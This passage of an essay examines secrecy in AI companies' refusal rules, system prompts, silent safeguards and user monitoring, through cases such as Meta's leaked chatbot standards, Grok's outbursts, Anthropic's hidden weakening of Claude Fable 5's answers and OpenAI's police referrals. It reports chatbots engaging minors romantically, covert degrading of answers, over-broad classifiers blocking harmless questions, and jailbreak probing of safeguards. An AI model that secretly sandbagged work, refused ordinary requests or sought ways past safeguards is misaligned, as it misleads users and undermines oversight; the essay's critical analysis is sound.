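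But software has to apply the rule, and it relies on wording, which users can easily change. Cofone and Strandburg were writing about automated decisions on people, who often cannot alter the relevant facts, such as a borrower's ten years of missed payments. A chatbot user, by contrast, writes almost everything the classifier reads. Their optimism therefore applies better to the written rule than to the classifier. The gaming argument gives a company a reason to hide the classifier, and perhaps a list of trigger phrases, but only a weak reason to hide what the model is supposed to refuse.

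### Fair notice and the right to complain

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that rules should be published. He imagined a king called Rex who wrote a legal code, kept it secret and decided his subjects' cases by it. His subjects resented being judged by rules they had no way of knowing. Fuller made publication one of eight requirements a system of rules must meet to count as law. He thought it worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred read the rules, partly because others follow the example of those who know them. People also cannot criticise rules they have never seen, or notice when officials ignore them.

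Fuller's argument has less force here than in criminal law, because a refusal is not a punishment and the student can go to a library. It has more force when a blocked request costs the user money, as some do with Fable 5, or might count against her account. She then has a fair claim to know in advance what not to ask.

Publication also gives her grounds for complaint. If the chatbot refuses even a general overview, she can point to the written rule and say the refusal was a mistake. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives this as one of the company's reasons for publishing, since a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is intended or a bug. OpenAI adds that published rules constrain the people who write them, because any change has to be explicit. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a complaint has merit, so publication alone is not accountability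 in Bovens's sense.

Fuller also required officials to apply the rules they had announced. AI companies cannot fully do this yet. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »*, reports that refusal is still a matter of probability, even in models that work from written principles. When the psychologist Ryan McBain repeatedly asked a leading model the same sensitive questions about suicide, it usually refused but occasionally answered. The student can therefore learn from a published rule how the model should handle her question, but she can't be certain that it will.

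### Meta's internal standards for chatbots

Outsiders can also find bad rules if they can read them. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. The document recorded approval by Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, according to Global News' copy of the Reuters story, *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

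The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to describe a child in terms that showed the child's attractiveness. They listed as acceptable a reply that praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. But chatbots could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* also quotes a ban on describing sexual actions to a child during roleplay. The standards also allowed a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and false stories about living people if the chatbot said the stories were untrue.

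Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and admitted that Meta had not enforced its policies consistently. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged. Meta refused to give Reuters the updated document.

The story prompted Senator Edward Markey to urge Meta again, in his *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, to keep minors away from its chatbots. Later in 2025 Meta changed how its chatbots treat teenagers, as The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025) reported. Parents could learn about some of the new behaviour from that announcement, but they could not use it to check what else the revised standards allowed.

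Publishing the passages on children would not have helped anyone do harm, because nobody needs to evade a rule that already permits too much. Premise 1 of the protective argument therefore fails for these passages. Publication would probably have led Meta to remove them sooner, since it acted quickly when one news agency asked about them. Meta may have kept the standards private for ordinary commercial reasons rather than for safety, so this case is evidence about the harm secrecy can do, not about whether a safety claim was honest.

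Parts of Meta's AI rules might have been worth hiding. The document contained detailed sample prompts and images, some allowed and some not, including three similarly worded requests for sexualised pictures of Taylor Swift and a suggested way to deflect one of them. Someone trying to make such pictures could have learned a little by comparing the samples. Willison (2025), in *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*, found the confidentiality understandable, but also frustrating because such documents are among the best available accounts of how these systems are likely to behave. Meta could have published the rules without the riskier samples.

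No one knows how often secret rules are this bad. Meta's standards are probably not typical, because journalists are more likely to receive and report a shocking document than a dull one. But lawyers, engineers and an ethicist had approved the rules, so it is hard to treat the passages as one person's mistake. The company disowned them within weeks of a reporter's questions.

### What published specifications leave out

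OpenAI and Anthropic have published their behaviour specifications for some time, which shows that a leading company can disclose most of its written rules and stay in business. OpenAI published an example about growing a dangerous pathogen. It blacked out the hazardous details, which were the pathogen's name and the technique, but left enough to show the kind of question and the required refusal.

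OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said an earlier version of the Spec covered all the reasons the company intended its models to refuse. In its 2026 account of its approach, however, the company says it leaves out some internal policy distinctions, the details of training, and the parts of the product outside the model, such as monitoring and enforcement. The student can therefore read the rule on drug recipes, but not the finer distinctions staff draw within it or the thresholds any classifier applies to her question.

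She also cannot read the model's full reasoning about why it refused her. In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI gave two reasons for hiding such reasoning from users. The protective reason is that it may contain content that breaks the company's policies, and the other is that competitors might benefit from seeing it.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company dropped most of its style rules and organised the rest around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explained that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

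That may produce better answers, but it makes them harder to predict from the text. The student could more easily work out her position from a ban on quantities and temperatures than from an instruction to minimise harm. The revision keeps firm limits and many default rules, so the loss of notice may be small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in practice. He mainly complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. OpenAI had written in March that its examples are often near an important decision boundary, and such examples would help the student most.

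Anthropic's constitution relies even more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Readers can learn a lot from the constitution about how Anthropic wants Claude to think, but they may find it harder to show that a particular refusal was wrong.

Both companies' commitments are also weaker for models that governments use. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, models for American national-security customers, and listed as an advantage that they refuse less when working with classified information. When it published the constitution in January 2026, it said that the document covered its mainline, general-access models and that some models for specialised uses did not fully fit it. The public therefore knows that some government models follow different refusal rules but does not know all the differences, which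 makes those differences a shallow secret in Pozen's terms.

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec applied some prohibitions to every deployment, including bans on using its models for mass surveillance or to create biological weapons. But its promise that people should be able to see the important rules and reasons behind a model's behaviour covered only products that OpenAI sells directly to consumers. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 revision left this part of the document unchanged. OpenAI reasoned that users can always choose the consumer product. People do not have that choice when an official uses a model to examine their visa application or tax return, because the official chooses the product.

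A government may have a good reason not to publish how a model handles intelligence reports, but that reason would not cover every rule for every agency. The government could usually still publish the principle, the fact that a variant exists, and the name of the body that checks it.

### Publishing the system prompt

A company can change a model's behaviour much faster by editing its system prompt than by retraining it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began adding claims about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed a rogue employee and published Grok's system prompt.

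AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues that other companies should publish their system prompts too, and that governments should consider requiring it. If outsiders can read the prompt, an employee or chief executive cannot quietly use it to push a political view. It also cites a Google image generator that drew Vikings and Nazi soldiers as people of various races. The project traced this to an instruction in the prompt that also told the model not to reveal its guidelines.

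The proposal also covers behaviour specifications, because a patient company could build a subtler bias into the model through training. It allows narrow exceptions. For example, if a specification listed the most dangerous bomb-making techniques so that the model would avoid them, the company could black out the list, explain why, and have outside experts confirm that the hidden passage contained nothing else. This is close to what premise 5 requires. Readers would still have to trust the company to use the prompt it published, and the proposal relies on corporate law and whistleblower protections to punish lying.

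Most of a typical prompt seems harmless to publish. For example, Willison quotes an instruction for OpenAI's coding tool Codex that forbids talk of goblins, trolls and raccoons unless they are clearly relevant. Someone trying to get around the rules could learn something from a list of forbidden subjects or the wording of a safety instruction, but if the prompt is a company's only safeguard against its system helping someone build a bomb, that is a more serious weakness than publishing the prompt.

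Grok also shows that a prompt can reveal little about how a model will behave. In July 2025, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes two faults that xAI then found in the new Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found a joke about the earlier incident and called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompt and published the details. Someone reading the old prompt would have had trouble predicting either fault, because both arose where the model had no instruction to follow.

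Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* argues that prompts show what developers intend but offer only weak guarantees about what a model will do. Even the origin of the "white genocide" incident is in some doubt. The supposed instruction came from Grok's own explanation, which the AI Futures Project warns may be inaccurate. Some people suspected a separate tool rather than the prompt.

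Few developers publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of its prompts and Anthropic with publishing prompts and logging changes, though Anthropic omitted tool descriptions and did not cover access through its API. The institute found no such transparency for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. By late April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major laboratory to publish the prompts for its chat products, which conflicts with the institute's account of xAI unless xAI had stopped in the meantime or he did not count it. xAI also released Grok 4 without a system card, so its openness about prompts did not extend to its safety tests.

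### How far outside testing can replace disclosure

A company might reply that nobody needs to read its rules, because anyone can test what the model does. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that tests models on a large scale. The index combines five sets of tests, one of which checks whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals. Its score gives more weight to how often a model refuses harmful requests, but also counts how often it answers harmless ones of the same type, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come top.

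Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, so the results reflect the refusals a customer would get. It tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without added classifiers, since a determined attacker could leave them out. Both choices make the index more informative about real behaviour than a specification, so a company that published excellent rules but ignored them could still score badly.

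A single score can hide large differences, though. Suppose one model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and answers 80 per cent of harmless ones, while another refuses 90 per cent and answers 96 per cent. Both would score 92 in an average that gave refusing harmful requests double weight, but the first would refuse harmless requests five times as often. Artificial Analysis also shows refusal rates separately, so readers could see that the models differ, but not whether their developers intended the difference.

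The index also leaves out the most disputed rules. It starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgement. That is sensible for a first version, but it means the index would not have covered Meta's passage on race and intelligence. Guillaud passes on a warning from the journalist Arthur Holland Michel that the better AI becomes at refusing to cause harm, the better it will be at suppressing ideas that threaten only the people who write the rules. Testers could look for such suppression, but they would have to guess which ideas to try.

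Rare failures are easy to miss too. If a model answers a forbidden question once in 50 attempts, about two-thirds of testers who ask it 20 times will see only refusals. Testers also withhold information. Scale AI, whose FORTRESS test underlies part of the index, keeps some of its prompts private so that they do not end up in training data. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View* (Libert and Henselmans, 2026) found that widely circulated safety prompts can create narrow blind spots in models trained on them, which makes later results misleading. This is a fairly good case for secrecy, because the tester can still publish the method, the scores and the rest of the questions.

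Testing can show how a chatbot behaves without showing whether the company's rules allow that behavior. Before Meta's chatbot standards leaked, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's chatbots flirted with teenagers and engaged in sexual roleplay with them. A reader could have concluded from the conversations alone that the safeguards were failing. The leaked standards showed that Meta had approved some romantic conversation with children, so better enforcement of its rules would not have stopped it.

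## Safeguards that act without telling the user

When a chatbot refuses a question, the user can see the refusal and can complain, reword the question or ask elsewhere. But a company can also build a safeguard that acts without any sign, so the user does not know to do any of these.

### Three forms of concealment

Suppose a university researcher asks a chatbot to write code for training a small language model, and her request sets off a safeguard. The company could conceal this in three ways:

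- **A secret rule.** She sees a notice that the system has blocked her request or passed it to a weaker model, but she does not learn what set it off.
- **A hidden switch.** A weaker model answers as well as it can, and she assumes that the model she chose wrote the code.
- **A disguised weakening.** The system deliberately makes the model do worse than it could, and she receives the result as if it were the model's normal work.

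Silent interventions are safeguards that change or weaken an answer without telling the user. They include hidden switches and disguised weakening. A secret rule makes it harder for users to predict what the system will block, but they can still see when it blocks them and go elsewhere. After a hidden switch, users get honest work from a model they did not choose. Disguised weakening can leave them worse off than a refusal would, because they may spend weeks relying on code that somebody made worse on purpose.

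### The Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traced the controversy that followed to a statement on page 13 of the 319-page system card. The statement was about requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that prepare their training data, spreading training across many machines, or designing AI chips.

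In cybersecurity, biology and distillation, Fable 5 used visible fallbacks to another model, which was then Claude Opus 4.8. By contrast, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards on frontier development "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would go on answering, but less effectively. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage, which lists three methods. Anthropic could alter the prompt before it reached the model. It could also use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of its parameters.

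Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. A targeted organisation might have noticed a much larger effect. If 0.1 per cent of organisations accounted for all the affected requests, and each sent average traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30 per cent of their requests. The real share was probably lower, since organisations that build AI are likely to be heavy users.

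In the passage, Anthropic gave two reasons for the limit. It feared speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also said its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and argued that a technical limit would avoid helping the people most willing to break those terms. Both are reasons to restrict the help Fable 5 gives, but Anthropic did not explain there why it had to hide the restriction.

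Criticism began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he described a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him as "categorically misaligned" and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier, as it had for its other areas of concern.

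Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected to the limit itself. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow.

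Anthropic backed down on Wednesday, the day after the launch, and apologised for making what it called "the wrong tradeoff". It said users would now see when a flagged request fell back to Opus 4.8, and programmers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company also gave a national-security reason for keeping the limit. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips.

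The change addressed Lambert's main complaint. He praised Anthropic for acting quickly but wrote that the change did not fully repair trust. The change did not address Howard's objection, because a visible limit stops a rival's research just as a hidden one does. It also could not settle Ball's suspicion about motives, which depends on other evidence.

On 11 June Anthropic replaced the system card on its site with a revised version. *System Card* (2026) states in its changelog that an earlier version described different safeguards, and it lists the sections that changed. Section 1.5 now describes the visible fallback and no longer includes the estimates of 0.03 per cent of traffic and 0.1 per cent of organisations. Readers who want the original wording have to find an old copy or a quotation such as Willison's.

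In a section on the model's welfare, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls "apparent distress" in the model. It says the version it launched did not increase signs of distress. The reasoning failures also matter to users, because they suggest that a company may have trouble weakening a model only in the way it intends.

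### When a weakened answer becomes deception

Philosophers commonly define deceiving someone as intentionally causing her to hold a belief one knows to be false. Keeping a rule secret need not do this. A researcher who sees a notice knows that a rule applied to her and lacks only the details. But secretly switching her to another model deceives her if the company intends her to think that the model she chose is still answering. That intent is easiest to show if the screen still displays the chosen model's name.

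When a weakening is disguised, the user falsely believes that the answer is the model's normal effort. Anthropic could reply that it meant to slow down certain projects, not to make anyone believe anything. But the method slows a project only while people trust the answers. If a researcher knew the code was deliberately poor, she would discard it and use another tool. The company therefore needs her to hold the false belief, even if it would prefer that she had never asked.

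Anthropic's constitution similarly tells Claude to be open when it declines a task, and treats delivering a watered-down result while pretending otherwise as a form of dishonesty. That rule covers the model's own choices. The Fable 5 safeguard would have weakened the model from outside, but it would have misled the user in the same way.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought the hidden safeguard was a serious mistake, but he also raised an objection to its critics. Every AI company limits some of its models' answers in ways users can't see, for instance by training them to avoid sexual or violent material. If that is acceptable, the dispute is only about how much hidden limiting to allow.

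He is right that users never see everything that shapes an answer, but ordinary training affects everyone who uses the model, so reviewers and benchmarks can detect its effects. The Fable 5 safeguard would have made the model worse for particular requests while the published scores still reflected its full performance. Buyers who can allow for a product's general weaknesses cannot allow in the same way for one that appears only when the seller dislikes their project.

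Anthropic did disclose the practice, and a general notice of this kind can remove the deception in some settings. People in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo, so the doctors do not deceive them by not saying who got one. But somebody tells each participant this beforehand, in terms they can understand, and they can decline to take part. They can also usually find out what they got when the trial ends.

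A paragraph on page 13 of a 319-page document does much less for users, most of whom never open a system card. Rival laboratories, whose work the safeguard was meant to slow, had good reason to read it closely, so the notice was more likely to reach them than a student. A student who did read it would have learned that Fable 5 did not always give its best answer, but not which answers were weakened, so she could still have mistaken a weakened answer for a good one.

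The notice was also valuable because it made the secret shallower, in Pozen's terms. Like Fuller's published laws, it did not need many readers, because a few alerted everyone else within hours. The public could therefore hold Anthropic to account for the policy, even though the notice did not tell any user what had happened to her own request.

### A failed experiment

Suppose the researcher has an idea for making small models learn faster. She asks Fable 5 to write the training code, runs the experiment and finds no improvement. Her idea may be wrong, or the code may be worse than it should be.

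Suppose she initially thought her idea had an even chance of being right. A right idea would show an improvement in 80 per cent of experiments with good code, but in only 30 per cent with weakened code. A wrong idea would, by luck, appear to show an improvement in 10 per cent of experiments, whether the code was good or weakened. The table covers 100 researchers with right ideas and 100 with wrong ones.

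| What the researcher knows about the code | Right ideas that fail | Wrong ideas that fail | Chance that a failed idea was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is full-strength | 20 | 90 | 18% |
| The system weakened it | 70 | 90 | 44% |
| Either is equally likely | 45 | 90 | 33% |

If she knows that the code is full-strength, she should probably give up the idea. If she knows it is weak, she should repeat the experiment with better code, because the first run taught her little. When she cannot tell, she may abandon a good idea or waste months on a bad one. Running the same code again will not help much, because a deliberate weakness, unlike bad luck, will still be there. She could check the code line by line or have another model write it, but then she loses much of the benefit of using Fable 5.

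Anthropic's figure of 0.03 per cent is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with training models. If it were her own risk, it would reassure her, since it would leave the chance at 18 per cent. But mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that much of the code for training a frontier system follows the same patterns as code for a small model, so a classifier cannot determine from that code which one the user is building. She might reasonably put her own risk far above the average, even if the safeguard would not in fact have affected her.

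With a visible fallback, the user knows that Opus 4.8 wrote the code and can decide whether to rely on it. mkotlikov calls a mistaken refusal that the user can see "recoverable", because she can find a way round it. If she sees no notice, she may treat the failure as evidence against her idea.

Visible safeguards also help people who compare models. In Anthropic's tests on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands to a computer, Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent and Mythos 5, the same model without the additional safeguards, scored 88 per cent. Anthropic could report that 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's trials had hit a safety refusal and fallen back to Opus 4.8. If a safeguard silently weakened the answers instead, an outside tester would see only a lower score and might conclude that the model was worse at the task.

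### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI has also moved users between models for safety reasons. On 2 September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would soon switch to a reasoning model for some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, users of an older model, GPT-4o, noticed the switches and complained. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, then said that the switching happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

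This was closer to a hidden switch than to a disguised weakening. OpenAI had given general notice and was sending people to a model that it expected to answer them better. But a user who did not ask could mistake the reply for GPT-4o's, and someone in distress is unlikely to ask. A short label on the reply would have disclosed the switch without revealing which of the user's words had caused it.

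In February 2026 OpenAI began sending requests in Codex, its coding tool, to an older model if it suspected them of being risky for cybersecurity. Some developers complained that Codex had not notified them. The older model was less capable than the one they had chosen, so a developer whose program kept failing might have blamed the newer model for the older one's mistakes. This was a milder version of the researcher's problem, because the older model was still trying to solve the task.

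In both cases the company could have kept the trigger secret and still announced the switch, so a safety reason for hiding the trigger does not necessarily justify hiding the switch.

### Why visible safeguards may block more harmless requests

Anthropic eventually gave a reason for hiding the result. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, its developer account said that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. Invisible safeguards can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release the model quickly with very few harmless requests setting off the safeguard.

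If a safeguard notifies users when it acts, someone trying to evade it can tell when to keep rewording a request. Mowshowitz compares this to giving everyone an oracle. To block the rewordings too, the company has to block far more than the dangerous requests, including many honest ones. If evaders get no signal, the company can block a narrower range of requests and affect fewer honest people.

Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but thinks it leaves out the harm caused by suspicion. The hidden safeguard acts on 0.03 per cent of requests, but he imagines that it makes people worry about 3 per cent, and that a visible safeguard would act on 0.3 per cent. Out of a million requests, the hidden safeguard would weaken the answers to 300 and leave users worrying about 30,000, while the visible one would send 3,000 to Opus 4.8. He prefers the visible safeguard because he considers Opus 4.8 a good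 model. His 0.3 and 3 per cent figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the worry, but many users said they believed the hidden safeguard acted on much more than 0.03 per cent of requests.

Another weakness in Anthropic's argument is that hiding the notice makes probing harder but does not prevent it. A rival laboratory could give the same task to several models and measure how well the resulting software runs. This would take many trials because answers vary between attempts. A company that spends millions on training can afford trials that a student cannot, so a disguised weakening is likely to fool students for longer than the rivals it was designed to stop.

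The launch bore out the claim that robust visible safeguards catch many harmless requests. Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8. In the revised system card, Anthropic admits that it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and promises to make its classifiers more precise later.

The visible safeguards were also hard to break, even for skilled people who saw the notices. Mowshowitz reports that about 2,000 private attempts against Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many kinds of request. Testers from the UK AI Security Institute needed a few hours to get an answer to a single offensive cybersecurity request, and two days to extend this to longer tasks.

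Later changes to Fable 5 help show how many of the false positives resulted from making the safeguard visible. When Anthropic restored the model in July after a government-ordered suspension, it added a stronger cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. This supports the original argument, because a stronger, visible safeguard caught more honest users.

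Anthropic then loosened its biology safeguards. It had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the classifier's rules to describe in detail the harmless uses it should allow, and retrained it. In early August it reported that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85 per cent in its tests. Users would still see a notice for each fallback.

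Most of the biology fallbacks at launch came from releasing a very broad classifier before a better one was ready; telling users about the fallbacks did not make them unavoidable. This fits what Anthropic had said about visible safeguards taking time, and eight weeks is a significant delay for a company competing with other developers. But that delay is a reason to launch later, or to accept more false positives for two months, rather than to conceal the safeguards long-term.

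The 85 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's own testing, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeated it without an independent check. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research, which leaves open whether a few more dangerous requests now get through. Users still had complaints, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an observer who joked that the model still would not explain how babies are made.

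Fable 5.1, released in September, is a similar test in cybersecurity. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. Even so, the model's safeguards caused fewer false positives than those of Fable 5 at launch, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model.

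Some of that improvement came from a change in the rules. Anthropic let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it considers mainly useful to defenders, while still blocking the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. This change would reduce the number of blocked requests even if the classifier were no better at telling requests apart. But Anthropic also measured fewer blocks on purely defensive work, such as patching known flaws, so the classifier probably improved as well.

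With Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic again combined strong safeguards with general access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs biomedical and cybersecurity organisations to its recently expanded verification programmes for access to Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) confirms that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Vetting lets some honest users get past a broad classifier without hiding from anyone that the classifier has acted, though it suits an established laboratory better than a student working alone.

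These results are about biology and cybersecurity, and a classifier for frontier AI development may be harder to refine. A dangerous pathogen is a different subject from a patient's cholesterol report, but the code for a frontier model may differ from a student's only in scale, which a single request often does not reveal. Anthropic's case for a hidden safeguard was therefore probably strongest in frontier AI development, where it tried one, but the risk of misleading an honest researcher was probably also highest there.

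A company can also hide detection without changing the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation, and Claude reports any potential harm and its priority for human review. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

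If a system flags a conversation without telling the user, the user still gets the model's full effort, and an evader gets no immediate sign of being flagged. But the evader also gets the answer, so a visible block is still better when one answer could help someone make a pathogen. Building a frontier model, by contrast, takes months and many requests, so a company that noticed the pattern after a week could close the account before most of the work was done. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, though, the system would flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, so someone would need to review each case before the company acted on it.

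## Secrecy about monitoring users and reporting them to police

A user can lose her account or be visited by police because of how a company handles a flagged conversation, and people outside the company learn very little about how its staff decide what to do.

### From a flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April 2026, describes how the company monitors ChatGPT users. Automated systems look for signs of danger in what people write and how they use the service. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with known prohibited material. If they flag a conversation, trained staff read it together with the surrounding messages, because software may fail to distinguish, for example, a novelist's story about a school shooting from a real threat.

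The reviewers may dismiss the flag, or OpenAI may ban the user. If the reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, they send the case for a deeper investigation, in which the risk is rated against structured criteria. OpenAI makes a referral (a report to police on its own initiative) when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

| Step | What OpenAI described in April 2026 | What it left out |
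|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | The kinds of tool it uses | How many conversations they flag, and how many of those are harmless |
| Human review | Reviewers' training, limited access and duty of confidentiality | How many reviewers there are, how fast they work, and how long OpenAI keeps what they read |
| Ban | Its aim to act at once, its search for the user's other accounts, and a right of appeal | How many users it bans and how many appeals succeed |
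| Referral | The general test, and the help of mental-health experts in hard cases | The structured criteria, the number of referrals and which police forces receive them |

OpenAI's monitoring is publicly known. Gizmodo had described an earlier OpenAI post that set out the same sequence of flag, human review and possible police report. But the novelist may never learn that somebody read her chats. OpenAI tells users it bans that they have broken its rules, but it did not mention notifying users whose flags it dismisses after review. Without that notice she can hardly complain about the review, although she could appeal if she were banned.

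How long a company keeps conversations also matters to her, because the police can obtain them later. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) hands over user data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had finished a report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards, but the report is internal.

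### Who might change their behaviour

The usual safety reason for withholding these details is that offenders who knew the threshold would keep their messages just below it. As with Swire's hidden cameras, this is a strong reason to hide the signals that trigger a flag but a weak one to hide the general test for a referral. OpenAI published that test with a warning that its criteria are flexible and that a user can be referred without stating a target, means and time, so an offender who reads it learns little he can rely on.

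A company might also fear that users in crisis would stop talking if they knew that staff could read their messages and call the police. Clinicians face a similar conflict when a patient threatens someone else. The fear is reasonable, because ChatGPT directs people in distress to helplines and doctors, which it cannot do once they stop using it. But this is a reason to hide the monitoring itself, and it works only while users wrongly believe that nobody else will read their messages. Clear rules might reassure some users. A man with suicidal thoughts, for example, may talk more freely if he knows that OpenAI's test for calling the police concerns danger to others.

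Disclosure could also spoil an investigation by warning a suspect. That is a good reason to keep one person's conversations private during the investigation, but it doesn't apply after the case ends or to yearly totals.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old shooter killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, by The Standard's count. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

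The fullest official description is a letter of 26 February from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the company should tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

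O'Leary did not describe the messages. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on company sources, that the user had described gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated calling the police. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, adds that some of them wanted to call and the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral.

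OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio that its test for reporting users to police at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". Someone who writes about shootings for days without any sign of a plan may be dangerous and still not meet that test. OpenAI had a reason for setting a high threshold. Edelson quotes its statement to the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could cause a young person "distress" if officers turned up unannounced. Protecting users from that distress is a reason to report fewer people, but not a reason to keep the criteria secret.

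After the shooting, OpenAI gave the Royal Canadian Mounted Police information about the account. The provincial government complained that OpenAI representatives had met its officials at a prearranged meeting the day after the attack and had not mentioned the account. Federal ministers pressed OpenAI for concrete action at a meeting on 24 February, and the company responded two days later with O'Leary's letter.

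She disclosed that OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria with outside experts several months earlier. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account it banned in June. She also said the shooter had opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it found this account only after the shooter's name became public. She promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on the thresholds of the automated systems. She also promised to work with the government on the referral criteria and on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement".

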